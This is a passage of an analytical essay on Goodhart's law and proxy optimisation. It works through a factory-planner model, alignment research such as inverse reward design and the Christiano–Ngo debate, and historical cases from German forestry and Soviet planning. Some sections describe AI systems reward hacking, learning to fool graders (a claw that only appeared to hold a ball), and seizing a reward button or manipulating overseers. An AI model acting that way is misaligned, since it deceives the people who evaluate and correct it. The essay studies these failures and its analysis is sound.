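| 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3.65 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 0 |

The measure and the true value rise together up to eight hours of output, so an owner who checked the results would conclude that the measure works. The damage begins when the planner runs out of slack. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a similar result for agents of limited capability, which it calls "Goldilocks' law".

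Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has several features, and people want more of each, but a resource constraint stops all of them from rising together. The planner optimises a proxy that depends on only some of the features. If it settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. In the example, a plan that left an hour for upkeep would not be final, because the planner could still raise its score by moving part of that hour to output.

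Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if pushed far enough, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. They illustrate this with a simulated recommendation system that serves four values: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the system optimises only two of these, whichever two they are, total value rises, levels off and then falls.

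The model assumes that each feature uses up resources that could have gone to the others. This isn't quite true of a factory, where some upkeep also protects output. The theorem applies only to upkeep that doesn't protect output, such as work that keeps finished parts from cracking years later.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that the condition in the main theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm follows only if the omitted features can fall far enough. In the square-root example, upkeep cannot go below zero hours, so a plant that starts with two hours on each task ends up better off, at 3.16 instead of 2.83. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

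Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has some omitted feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy will then miss the best outcome. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any state that minimises that feature would be worse than today. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The square-root plant meets this second condition if it starts at five and five, but not if it starts at two and two. If both tasks are essential, the plant meets it whenever it starts with some of each. Neth's conditions are easier than the original to check against a real plant, since they mostly depend on whether the plant could do without upkeep. Like the original, they describe only where optimisation ends and don't show how soon the harm begins.

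Adding the missing features to the proxy does not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives a condition under which some proxies are catastrophic even though they depend on every feature people care about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how a small error in the proxy can cause serious failure, depending on where the error occurs. In its main example, an agent must pass through an intermediate stage to reach a goal with a large reward, and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a little reward for the intermediate stage, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever. A factory planner given a small bonus for each day its steel stores were full might likewise keep them full and stamp very little steel.

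### What if the planner doubts its own objective?

The main reply to these theorems is that a planner doesn't have to take its stated objective literally. In the square-root example, a planner that gives upkeep half the weight it deserves maximises √x + ½√y. It chooses eight hours of output and two of upkeep, for a true value of 4.24, about 95% of the maximum. A planner can therefore badly underrate upkeep and lose little, because the first hours of upkeep add the most value. With a tenth of the proper weight, it gets 77% of the maximum, compared with 71% if it ignores upkeep.

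A planner could arrive at the half weight because it is unsure what the owners value. If it thinks they are equally likely to value upkeep fully or not at all, the expected value of a plan is √x + ½√y, so it spends eight hours on output and two on upkeep. Compared with spending all ten hours on output, this plan scores 0.33 lower if upkeep turns out not to matter and 1.08 higher if it does.

Uncertainty helps even more when neglect would be ruinous. If the planner thinks the true value is equally likely to be x × y or just x, it chooses 5.5 hours of output (x) and 4.5 of upkeep (y). If upkeep is essential, that yields 24.75 out of a possible 25. The protection is much weaker if the planner thinks upkeep is unlikely to be essential. A planner that puts the chance at 10% spends only half an hour on upkeep and gets 4.75 if upkeep is essential.

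Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a method for arriving at such beliefs. The planner treats the stated objective as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account the situation the designer had in mind when writing it. In symbols,

P(true objective | stated objective) ∝ P(stated objective | true objective, intended setting) × P(true objective)

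The first term on the right is large if pursuing the stated objective in the intended setting would have produced good results, as measured by the true objective. Suppose the owners wrote "maximise output" for a plant where an outside contractor always did five hours of upkeep. They would have written the same thing whether or not they cared about upkeep, so the instruction is no evidence of whether they did. If the planner later gains control of the upkeep hours, it should be as unsure about their value to the owners as it was before it read the instruction. If the owners had known that the planner controlled upkeep when they wrote the instruction, leaving upkeep out would be some evidence that they didn't care about it.

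In one test of the method, a simulated robot encountered lava, although its designer had specified rewards only for a world of grass and dirt paths. A robot that took the rewards literally had no reason to avoid the lava. If it instead treated them as evidence of what the designer wanted, it could recognise that they did not cover lava, and with a cautious planning rule it went around.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and three of the same colleagues had introduced a year earlier, models a person and a machine as partners in a game. They share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The machine does better by watching the person and asking questions, and the person does better by acting in ways that teach the machine. In the square-root example with even odds, finding out whether upkeep matters before dividing the hours is worth 0.28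 on average. This is the value of information again, applied to the planner's goal instead of the state of a press. Such a planner could also learn from the operator's stoppages. If the owners have let her stop presses for thirty years, they probably value something that parts per shift doesn't measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also support this approach by showing that, in their model, people can guarantee improvement if they keep updating the proxy to include whichever features matter most at the margin. The guarantee holds as long as some features matter more than others, the planner doesn't waste resources, and it doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. In the plant, owners who saw output at eight hours and upkeep at two would tell the planner to work on upkeep for a while.

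Neth objects that such updating requires people to measure every feature at some point and to know how much each one matters, and that people usually use a proxy because they can't do this. He considers a more modest strategy of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving or declining. An operator who notices that the presses are running rougher than last year could provide that without being able to put a figure on upkeep.

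### Features that nobody has listed

Weighting can help only with features that the planner represents. Suppose the work has a third part, z, that nobody has listed, such as the operator's habit of letting a press warm up before a difficult job. The true value is √x + √y + √z, and the best plan divides the ten hours equally for a total of 5.48. A planner that knows only about output and upkeep, and weighs them perfectly, spends five hours on each and none on z. Its plan is worth 4.47, or 82% of the best. If all three parts are essential and the value is their product, its plan is worth nothing. Being uncertain about the weights of x and y would not lead the planner to spend time on z.

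To that planner, the warm-up looks like idle time. Each hour taken from z seems to lose nothing and adds to something the planner values, so its search for better plans will tend to favour plans that remove z, rather than leaving z to chance.

A planner can protect against this to some extent by treating any large departure from current practice as risky. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a planner which holds all the omitted features constant cannot overoptimise in their model, though they expect such a planner to be difficult to build when the set of features is large and unknown. Leaving the operator's routine alone is an easy way to approximate this. It preserves whatever her routine protects, even if neither she nor the planner knows what that is, but it also preserves whatever in the routine wastes time.

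*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why the gap may be permanent. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. This violates the standard Bayesian assumption that the truth is among the possibilities an agent considers, and several theoretical guarantees no longer apply. The paper lists Goodhart's law among the problems of handing a goal to a more intelligent agent.

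This raises the question of whether the uncertain planner can trust its prior beliefs about the owners' values when it judges plans that it selected for looking good by those same beliefs. A planner is unlikely to find a plan that exploits a gap in its beliefs if it compares only ten, but it may find several if it compares ten million. Those plans will rank near the top because the gap makes them look better than they are. This is regressional Goodhart inside the planner's own judgement, or extremal Goodhart if the winning plans are unlike anything in its experience. If the planner knew how its errors were distributed, it could discount the best-looking plans as it discounted the lucky schedule, but it can't work out that discount for a feature it has never represented.

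Limiting the planner's search, as *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends for AI systems in general, would reduce this risk but also rule out some plans that are as good as they look. Stopping when results get worse would rule out fewer good plans, but it depends on seeing the damage in time. For example, a factory that cuts maintenance in January may set output records until autumn while several of its presses wear out.

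## Does training on measurable results produce planners that want measurable results?

The theorems about proxies assume a planner that maximises the figure its owners wrote down. An AI system trained by trial and error doesn't necessarily have that figure as its goal. Training adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, and several goals could produce that behaviour. A factory planner trained on parts per shift might end up with the goal of making parts, getting approval from whoever grades it, or doing what the owners want. How it treats the press operator could depend on which goal it learned.

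### Getting what people can measure

In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), headed "You get what you measure", Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't, since it lets them test huge numbers of strategies against anything they can measure quickly. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants is a different problem, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good.

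He expects institutions to adopt proxies that work for a while and then fail. For example, a company's profit roughly tracks its value to consumers until manipulating them becomes the easiest way to earn more. A police force can improve its crime figures by suppressing complaints. At first people notice such problems and patch the proxies. As the systems become more complex, patching also requires automated trial and error, which people again judge by something measurable. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

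This describes what failure would look like. In the comments, Christiano says his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Could a planner learn a vague goal?

Richard Ngo, another AI alignment researcher, challenged the argument about two years later, and the two debated it at length in online comments. Ngo had first taken Christiano to be describing narrow systems that optimise a number without understanding much else. He argued that such systems could not hide police failures from surveys or overcome public objections, as the systems in the story do, because that would require reasoning about many things that nobody measures. He thought a system with such general abilities should also be easier to train towards vague goals, just as people can follow vague instructions after very few examples.

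Christiano replied that he had never meant narrow systems. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, a comment by a reader who had made the same mistake, restates the issue as how a model's goals generalise beyond its training. A model might learn to "produce high scores" instead of to help people get what they want. Human feedback doesn't obviously fix this, because the model might learn to do whatever earns high ratings. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, a review of a paper by Ngo and his co-authors, describes a small example. A system trained to grab a ball with a claw learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

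Real plans often take months or years to produce results, which makes them hard to train on. Ngo therefore expects developers to train systems to reason well on short tasks and then rely on them to apply that reasoning to long ones. People do this when they start work in an unfamiliar field. They learn subtle concepts from spoken instructions and feedback, then pursue them, including those that are hard to count. A planner trained on week-long scheduling problems might similarly understand an instruction to keep the plant in good condition for ten years.

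Christiano answers that a system can understand a goal without being motivated by it. The trained system may know exactly what it is doing, but its developers work by trial and error, because they choose systems by their results without understanding how the systems produce those results. Developers may be able to find a system that pursues a measurable goal this way, but he sees no comparable way to find one that pursues a goal they can't measure.

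He also lists several ways in which a system could learn to plan further ahead without acquiring a better goal. A model that predicts one day ahead could repeat the step to predict a hundred days ahead. A method for combining hours into days might also combine months into years. Or the system could gather money and influence now and decide later how to use them. If the factory planner wanted only parts, each of these would help it get more parts over ten years. A system could therefore generalise from short to long horizons without generalising from what can be measured to what can't.

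Ngo replies that long tasks often differ in kind from short ones. Reducing reported crime over ten minutes has little to do with reducing it over ten years, so training on the short task leaves it unclear what the system would want in the long one. But following instructions applies to both, and almost every training task is an example of it. He therefore expects a general motive to follow instructions to carry over to long tasks.

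Christiano objects that "do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly" also applies to every task and may fit the training data better. Suppose a system trains on 1,000 tasks, and the best work gets the best rating on 950 of them, but on the other 50 the grader prefers something that only looks good. A system that aims at ratings can get top marks on all 1,000, while one that aims to do good work will lose marks on the 50. If the system discovers how to fool the grader, training will push it towards aiming at ratings.

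Ngo accepts that such cases favour ratings, but he thinks a system will probably form its basic motives before it becomes good at fooling people, when following instructions is still the easiest way to score well. The system also reads the instructions as it works but may not see the ratings, so the instructions are a more natural basis for a goal. He calls his intuitions on this point very fuzzy. Christiano thought models at the time were already responding to quirks in how people labelled or evaluated their work.

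Neither of them claims that training on a measure always produces a system that wants the measure. Christiano is unsure whether AI systems will pursue the objectives used in training, unrelated values that arise along the way, or a mixture. He tells pessimists that the chance of a good generalisation, if people really try, is at least 25% or 50%, and tells optimists that it is at most 50% or 75%.

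### Would a clever machine know what people meant?

A simpler objection is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people wanted. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised it in a public debate on AI risk, in response to an example in which an AI is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause carbon emissions. She called the example "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence" because it assumes a machine that is smarter than humans in every respect but doesn't understand why they made the request. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* traces the phrase to Richard Loosemore, in 2012 or earlier.

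The objection counts against scenarios in which the planner misunderstands what its owners want. A planner that can run a factory will know that its owners don't want it to ruin the presses, and more capable planners should make fewer such mistakes. But the objection doesn't show that the planner will act on what it knows. Workers paid per part don't always look after their machines, even when they know their employer wants them to.

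Understanding can still help if developers can connect the planner's goal to it. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* argues that early writers on AI risk overlooked this option because they thought a system might become superhuman very suddenly, so that developers would have to specify its goals before it understood anything. Neural networks have turned out to learn at a more predictable pace, so developers can pause training when a model has a reasonable grasp of human values but is not yet dangerously capable. They can then direct its motives towards a concept it has learned, without having to define it themselves.

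In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a limited set of a language model's answers, and the model extends their preferences to new cases because it already represents many of the concepts behind them. Developers could also give an agent its goals in ordinary language. If a system has a separate component that assigns value to outcomes, developers could instead get the system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, then set that component to value the concept highly. According to the essay, such methods would probably produce only a rough match with human values. The essay leaves open whether the match would last as the system learned more or faced new circumstances.

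If this works, the factory's owners would only need to pick out the concept of a well-run plant in a planner that had already learned it. They would not need to write down everything that makes a plant well run, including things the operator knows and they don't. But they would have to use their own examples and judgements to pick out the concept, so the planner might instead learn the concept of a plant that looks well run to them.

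### Evaluations too expensive to use in training

Ngo's other main argument relies on the difference between feedback used to train a system and feedback used to decide whether to keep using it. Training feedback has to be cheap because a system needs so much of it. People can spend far more on evaluating a system already in use, and Ngo imagines whole academic disciplines studying the behaviour of the most powerful ones. Another participant in the discussion suggested that this evaluation could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. A system never trained on these evaluations has had no practice at gaming them, so a good result is better evidence that it is doing what people want.

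Christiano expects the difference to be much smaller in practice, because developers will look for training methods that produce models that do well in the expensive evaluations, and may train models to predict the results of those evaluations. He also thinks both kinds of feedback differ from what people really want, which they can't define clearly. In his simplified example, the training feedback is a human judgement after a week, the later evaluation is a judgement after a year, and people care about the judgement they would make after a hundred years. A system trained on the one-week judgement could also do well on the one-year judgement but fail to do well on the hundred-year one.

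Ngo replies that choosing systems by their results over a year is too slow to have much influence on what they want. Simple arithmetic supports him. If a company runs 16 planners for a year and keeps the best, its choice conveys at most four bits of information (log₂ 16). A million pass-or-fail grades during training can convey up to a million bits.

But Christiano suggests that a small amount of data might be enough if a model already understands the world and training only has to select a motive. Choosing between two goals the model already represents takes one bit of information. A yearly evaluation could then have a large effect, as long as the goals lead to visibly different results by the end of the year. But a planner that wants a sound factory and one that wants to pass the annual inspection might both pass, in which case the inspection would not select between them.

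### Do organisations that chase numbers win?

Even if some AI systems learn good goals, systems with measurable goals might gradually displace them. Christiano argues that measurable goals are easier to pursue, so the people and firms that pursue them tend to be more successful and control a growing share of resources. Machine learning would increase their advantage.

Ngo thinks this holds only where an organisation's success depends on people who look at simple metrics. Crude metrics are a handicap, he says, when success depends on real outcomes. A firm that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximises sustainable growth, and a firm that maximises short-term customer retention will lose customers in the long term. He is more worried about organisations that depend on politicians, who may judge them by a few figures. But he doubts that politicians face much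 pressure to optimise, since they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP.

Christiano answers that making money or surviving over the long term is also easy to measure. Successful firms benefit from the way their short-term figures lead naturally to these longer-term ones. He adds that charities often use a bottom-line metric too, and seem better at achieving the goals it captures. He thinks the main advantage of a measurable goal is internal coherence and stability. He doesn't explain in his comments how this works, but a firm could plausibly use a single figure to settle disputes between departments and notice when it has drifted off course.

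Ngo's argument is convincing for crude metrics, and Christiano's for the broader class of measurable goals. A plant that maximised parts per shift would lose out to competitors if its presses kept breaking. A plant that maximised its profits over ten years might not, even if it sold parts that cracked after two years in machines whose owners never traced the fault. The operator's skill is safe from competition only to the extent that it eventually benefits the firm financially.

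### What would test these claims?

Much of the disagreement is empirical. To test whether planning carries over to longer tasks, researchers could train systems on tasks of up to a day and evaluate them on tasks lasting a month. This would not show whether the systems pursue the right goal on the longer tasks. To test that, researchers need tasks whose right answers they know but withhold from the people who supervise the training.

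Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, discusses proposed experiments that would train a model to answer honestly on tasks its supervisors can check, then test whether it stays honest on tasks they can't. In one, the model would describe the tone of a text without direct training on that task. In another, people who know no French would supervise the model's answers to questions about French. They could check whether the answers agreed with each other, and the experimenters could check whether the answers were true.

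Uesato put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%. He expected the model to do well enough to impress many people, but also to give more plausible but wrong answers than a directly supervised model would. Someone he was debating hoped that enough consistency checks would rule out most dishonest ways of answering. Uesato replied that a model could pass such checks by being completely honest, coherent but often inaccurate, or anything in between. He made his forecast before the experiments, which he thought were important to run.

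A negative result would count against the hope that good goals simply carry over from measurable tasks, but not against what Uesato calls scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them check work that would otherwise be too hard to check. For example, an AI assistant might summarise the arguments on both sides of a question or break the question into parts that people can judge.

Researchers could run a similar test on factory planning. They would train a planner on decisions whose effects appear within a week and instruct it to protect the long-term condition of the plant. They would then give it decisions from real plants where the damage took two years to appear, with the later records removed. If it protected the plants only when damage would show up in the next inspection, that would favour Christiano's account. They would also need to ask the planner what it expected to happen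 after two years and compare its answer with its choice, to distinguish bad motives from bad predictions.

Settling the dispute about organisations requires different evidence. Ngo's account implies that firms which rely on crude metrics should do worst where customers can judge quality and switch to a competitor. If Christiano is right about internal coherence, organisations with clear numerical goals should stick to their plans more consistently, and should grow faster than similar organisations without such goals even when no outsiders see the figures.

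### Paying only for plans that worked

Another way to deal with imperfect measures is to delay the reward. In one proposal, a person has a reward button and is told not to press it until they are sure they won't regret it. In the main example, an AI system receives $100,000 and an instruction to make money. If the person can eventually withdraw $1 billion, they spend another year checking for lawbreaking or anything else they object to before pressing the button. The person alone decides what counts as objectionable, so the system has a reason to ask beforehand if it is unsure. Developers could also add a way to undo a reward's effects on the system if somebody later regretted giving it.

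People can often judge a result without understanding how someone achieved it. An umbrella's owner can tell that it keeps the rain off without knowing how to make one. In the factory, a delayed reward could reflect factors that nobody had listed. If skipping the operator's warm-up routine causes parts to crack after two years, owners who wait three years can withhold the reward without knowing that the routine mattered. A planner that expected this would have a motive to leave her routine alone. If the owners waited only one year, the cracks would not affect the reward.

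The delay makes learning very slow. A planner rewarded by a one-minute automatic test can go through about 525,600 consecutive rounds of trial and correction in a year, while one that waits a year for its reward gets through a single round. Running many plans at once would provide more data, but each round would still take a year, and few owners have many similar factories to experiment on. The planner would also get only one reward for a year of decisions, with no indication of which ones had led to it. By the time the reward arrived, the presses or the orders might have changed.

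A critic of the proposal argues that having people grade the results removes most of the value of automation, and that a broad instruction to make money leaves many loopholes. The proposer replies that the system can do the entire job itself, because the person only judges the final result. This seems right for tasks that end in something people can recognise as success. The proposer accepts that the method would not work for research into AI alignment, where people can accept wrong arguments and may never find out. The method also stops working once the system can seize the reward button or manipulate the person who presses it. The proposer compares the reward to an addictive drug that only one person can supply. The planner would still want its reward, and the owners would rely on being able to withhold it.

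Developers could train a model on past plans to predict how people will later judge a plan, then reward the planner for plans that the model rates highly. This would avoid some of the delay in waiting for people's judgements. Christiano thought it realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. But the prediction is itself a proxy, and training on it would push the planner towards plans that the model overrates.

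### Tests, reward models and rubrics

In 2025 and 2026, developers have generally trained language models first to predict large amounts of text and then on several kinds of reward at once. One kind, the verifiable reward, comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on such checks to train the reasoning of its R1 model, released in January 2025. It avoided learned reward models for that part of the training because it found that they could be vulnerable to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

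A model can't easily use flattery to score better on automatic checks, but these checks often cover only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still be difficult to maintain. A model trained on such tests might learn to aim for good programs or to do whatever makes the tests pass. Both goals lead to the same behaviour unless there is a way to pass the tests without writing a good program.

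A reward model is trained to predict human judgements and then scores another model's output. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a reward model scores A one point higher than B, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. People don't have to explain their choices, so the reward can reflect some of their tacit knowledge. If the operator compared pairs of maintenance plans, a reward model might learn to favour the ones she would trust, even if she couldn't say why. It would also learn any mistakes she made consistently. A planner trained on its scores would be learning to produce plans she would be likely to prefer, which is close to the goal that worries Christiano.

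A rubric is a list of stated criteria, and developers often use another language model to judge whether an answer meets them. This extends training to subjects such as medical advice, where there may be no single correct answer. The score is typically a weighted average. Suppose a rubric for factory plans gives five points for meeting all orders, three for staying within budget and two for describing a maintenance schedule. A plan that does all three scores 10 out of 10, whether or not anyone will carry out the maintenance. A plan that also pays for the operator's warm-up time, and so goes slightly over budget, scores 7. The rubric gives no credit for the warm-ups because its author didn't know about them.

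This way of training partly supports both Ngo's and Christiano's arguments. As Ngo expected, developers train models on many short tasks and then give them longer ones in ordinary language, and the models can follow instructions that no automatic check could fully capture. But as Christiano expected, developers also keep turning more of their judgements into rewards, including some they once used only to evaluate finished models. A planner trained this way would have learned from a very wide range of both instructions and scores. Its training would not by itself determine whether it followed the instructions or the scores in a factory where they conflicted.

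## What happened when human planners relied on what they could count?

Human planners have managed forests, farms and whole economies by numbers for more than two centuries. Like an AI planner trained on both instructions and scores, they often had a duty to look after something and a figure that measured only part of it. Some didn't know what the figure left out, while others knew and kept relying on it.

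### A forest made to fit its tables

The best-known case is German scientific forestry, which Scott uses as a parable of state planning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). It developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800, when wood was running short and officials worried about revenue from state forests. Until then, foresters had divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to grow, and cut one plot a year. Income was hard to predict because plots of equal size held very different amounts of good timber.

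Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had his assistants count the trees in a sample plot. They walked through it side by side, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and marked every tree with the matching nail. They then subtracted the leftover nails from the number they had started with to get the number of trees of each size. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size, the *Normalbaum*, contained. With these tables, a forester could estimate the timber and revenue of an entire forest from his desk.

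The tables left out the grazing, food and medicines that peasants took from the forest, and also the underbrush and dead wood. These omissions did little harm until foresters began to reshape the forest to match the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce, which grows fast and sells well, became the main commercial tree in a country whose old forests had been mostly broadleaf. Workers with little experience could manage the new stands by following a few written rules.

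The peasants lost out immediately, but the owners did very well from the first rotation (the time from planting to harvest, which could be eighty years). Scott reports that the plantations reversed the decline in the wood supply and made so much money that few owners considered going back to mixed forest. Foresters in France, Britain's colonies and the United States adopted the German methods.

The trouble appeared after foresters planted the second rotation. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that the damage took about a century to show clearly and that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30%. On Scott's account, the first spruces had drawn on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Without fallen leaves and rotting wood, the soil became thinner, and the rows of identical trees were vulnerable to storms and spruce pests. Foresters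 later put up nest boxes for the birds that had lost their hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended imported ant colonies.

The forest followed the same pattern as the plant with ten hours to divide between output and upkeep. In both, the measure and the true value rise together until the slack runs out. The forest's slack was its soil, which took a lifetime to use up.

### How well does the forestry story hold up?

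The main sequence of events is well supported. *The Scientific Basis of Forestry* (Perry, 1998) also describes foresters clearing mixed forests for spruce, and reports that Germany began turning its state lands back to mixed forest in the 1960s. Officials had noticed a problem well before then. The Saxon finance ministry commissioned a study of declining spruce growth in Saxony's state forests, which Eilhard Wiedemann published in 1925.

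However, *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) found that spruce and beech stands on the region's oldest experimental plots were adding 10 to 30% more volume than in 1960. The study compares dates rather than successive rotations, so the forest could still be growing more slowly than it would have on undamaged soil. Scott also mentions the word *Waldsterben* (forest death) as a name for the worst results of monoculture. But the word became common in the 1980s, mostly for damage that people blamed on air pollution, so its popularity is weak evidence against spruce plantations.

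It is harder to say whether the owners would have done better without the plantations. An older official inventory, Bundeswaldinventur's *Timber increment at a high level*, puts the growth of German spruce at 15.3 cubic metres per hectare a year, against 10.3 for beech. Even if spruce growth fell by another 30%, it would be 10.7. These averages come from different sites, and beech wood is denser, so the real difference is smaller than it looks. The averages also leave out the risk of sudden loss, and since 2018 drought and bark beetles have killed spruce across large parts of Germany.

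The planners' goal also explains much of what happened. Perry describes the "soil rent" theory that German foresters developed in the mid-1800s, under which they charged interest on land and standing timber and sought the highest rate of return. At 3% interest, a sum due in eighty years is worth about 9% of the same sum today. A 30% loss on the next harvest would therefore have counted for less than 3% of the value of the present one. A forester who followed the theory might have planted spruce even after predicting the decline exactly.

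Some foresters did notice what the tables left out, and by the 1880s were warning of disease and exhausted soil in German monocultures. In the 1920s the Swedish forestry scientist Henrik Hesselman, who wanted forests to yield as much timber as possible, attacked pure conifer plantations as bad by the standards of rational management. *The Magic of One* (2011), by the German historian Frank Uekötter, argues that monoculture was only ever a practice, with no scientific theory of it. This weakens Scott's picture of forestry scientists who could not see past their own simplifications. Many foresters knew about the problems with monoculture, but owners had other goals and the evidence came slowly.

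### Soviet targets

Soviet collectivisation is the most terrible case in Scott's book. From 1929 the state forced peasants into large collective farms, set delivery quotas from inflated harvest estimates, and took grain even from villages that had almost nothing left. In *The Years of Hunger* (2004), R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft estimate that 5.5 to 6.5 million people died in the famine of 1931–33. Historians still dispute how far Stalin intended the deaths.

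The loss of experienced farmers and their local knowledge made harvests worse. But a planner that understood farming perfectly could still have starved the same villages if it wanted the grain for cities and export. Collectivisation is therefore better evidence about motive and unchecked power than about whether planners recognise practical skill.

Industrial planning is a better test, because the planners usually wanted useful goods. A factory's most important target was often its gross output in tonnes, metres or roubles. Managers earned substantial bonuses for meeting the plan and lost them if they missed it even narrowly. A steel mill gained by making its sheet thick when its target was in tonnes and thin when it was in square metres. A target in roubles favoured expensive materials, because their cost counted towards the value of the product.

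The American economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet émigrés who had worked in industry. In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), he describes managers who hid some of their capacity while the ministry was drawing up the plan, hoarded materials, and made whatever mix of products fulfilled the plan most easily. They also had reason to avoid doing too well, because planners tended to base each new target on the previous year's output, which economists call the ratchet effect.

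Suppose a plant can make 120 units a year and has a target of 100. Its manager earns a bonus of 10 for meeting the target and 1 for each unit above it, and each new target equals the previous year's output. If the plant makes 120 units every year, the manager earns 30 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, or 120 over ten years. If it makes 102 units in the first year and adds two every year, the manager earns 12 a year, for the same ten-year total. The slower route produces 90 fewer units over the decade, but it leaves spare capacity in every year except the last, so a manager worried about a broken machine or a late delivery will prefer it.

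### Why didn't knowing about the problem cure it?

Soviet leaders knew that the targets distorted production. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained in public that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because the plan measured chandeliers by weight. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed jokes about it. A major reform in 1965 gave more weight to sales and profit, and in 1979 the government introduced a measure meant to exclude the cost of materials, but the complaints continued.

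Alec Nove, a British economist who studied the Soviet system, explains much of this in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983). He estimates that the Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products, counting every size and type. No central office could decide how many of each the country needed, so planners had to set targets for totals that combined different products. A factory could meet any such total with a mix that customers didn't want. For example, a plan for 100 tonnes of nails leaves the sizes open and gives the factory a reason to make whichever are easiest.

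Soviet planners added targets for quality, variety and cost. These often conflicted, and managers gave priority to the one their bonuses and careers depended on, which was usually output. The leadership judged the ministries on the same totals, so an official who exposed a factory's useless output would also make his own ministry's results look worse.

Shortages forced ordinary customers to accept what they got, but the armed forces placed their own inspectors in defence factories and gave them the power to reject goods. The defence industry generally produced better work than the rest of the economy, partly because of these inspections and partly because it got better materials and staff. Still, the arrangement shows that a planner who can't describe quality can give a veto to someone who recognises it, such as a military inspector or a press operator with the authority to stop a press.

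Soviet leaders knew in general that totals misled them, but this was not enough, because they could not detect most individual distortions from Moscow and the people who could had little motive to report them.

### Dispersed knowledge and dishonest reports

The standard theoretical explanation for the failure of central planning comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argues that no single mind has all the facts about people's preferences and the available resources, because those facts exist only as scattered and sometimes contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people. If one mind did have them all, planning would be a problem of pure logic.

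Hayek grants that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he is concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. A manager knows about an idle machine, or about a worker whose skill the firm could use better. Such facts change daily, and statistics omit them because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A central planner who relies on statistics must therefore find some way to leave decisions to the person on the spot.

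That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and in Hayek's account prices supply it. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises, and thousands of users economise on tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. This makes it harder to contrast numbers with local knowledge, because a price is a single number that reflects what people with local knowledge chose to buy and sell. But prices leave out whatever no one trades, and German landowners could learn nothing about their soil from the price of spruce.

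Most of Hayek's examples are not tacit in the strict sense, since the shipper could say which steamer is half empty. Planners struggle to collect such facts because there are too many of them, they go out of date, and no one at the centre knows which to ask for. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999) places Scott in Hayek's Austrian tradition of argument against central planning. Scott's metis is harder to pass on than Hayek's facts, though, because much of it is tacit.

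Dishonest reporting is a separate problem from knowledge that cannot be written down. Hayek's argument would apply even if everyone told the planner the truth. A Soviet manager who hid 20 units of capacity knew the exact figure and could have reported it to Moscow, but he had a reason not to.

The two problems have different remedies. Soviet reformers in the early 1970s tried bonuses that rewarded managers for setting themselves ambitious but accurate targets, and the economist Martin Weitzman analysed the scheme in *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976). Suppose the ministry proposes a target of 100, and the manager may name a different target T. The bonus is

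2 × (T − 100) + 1 × (output − T) if output is at least T,

2 × (T − 100) − 3 × (T − output) if output falls short.

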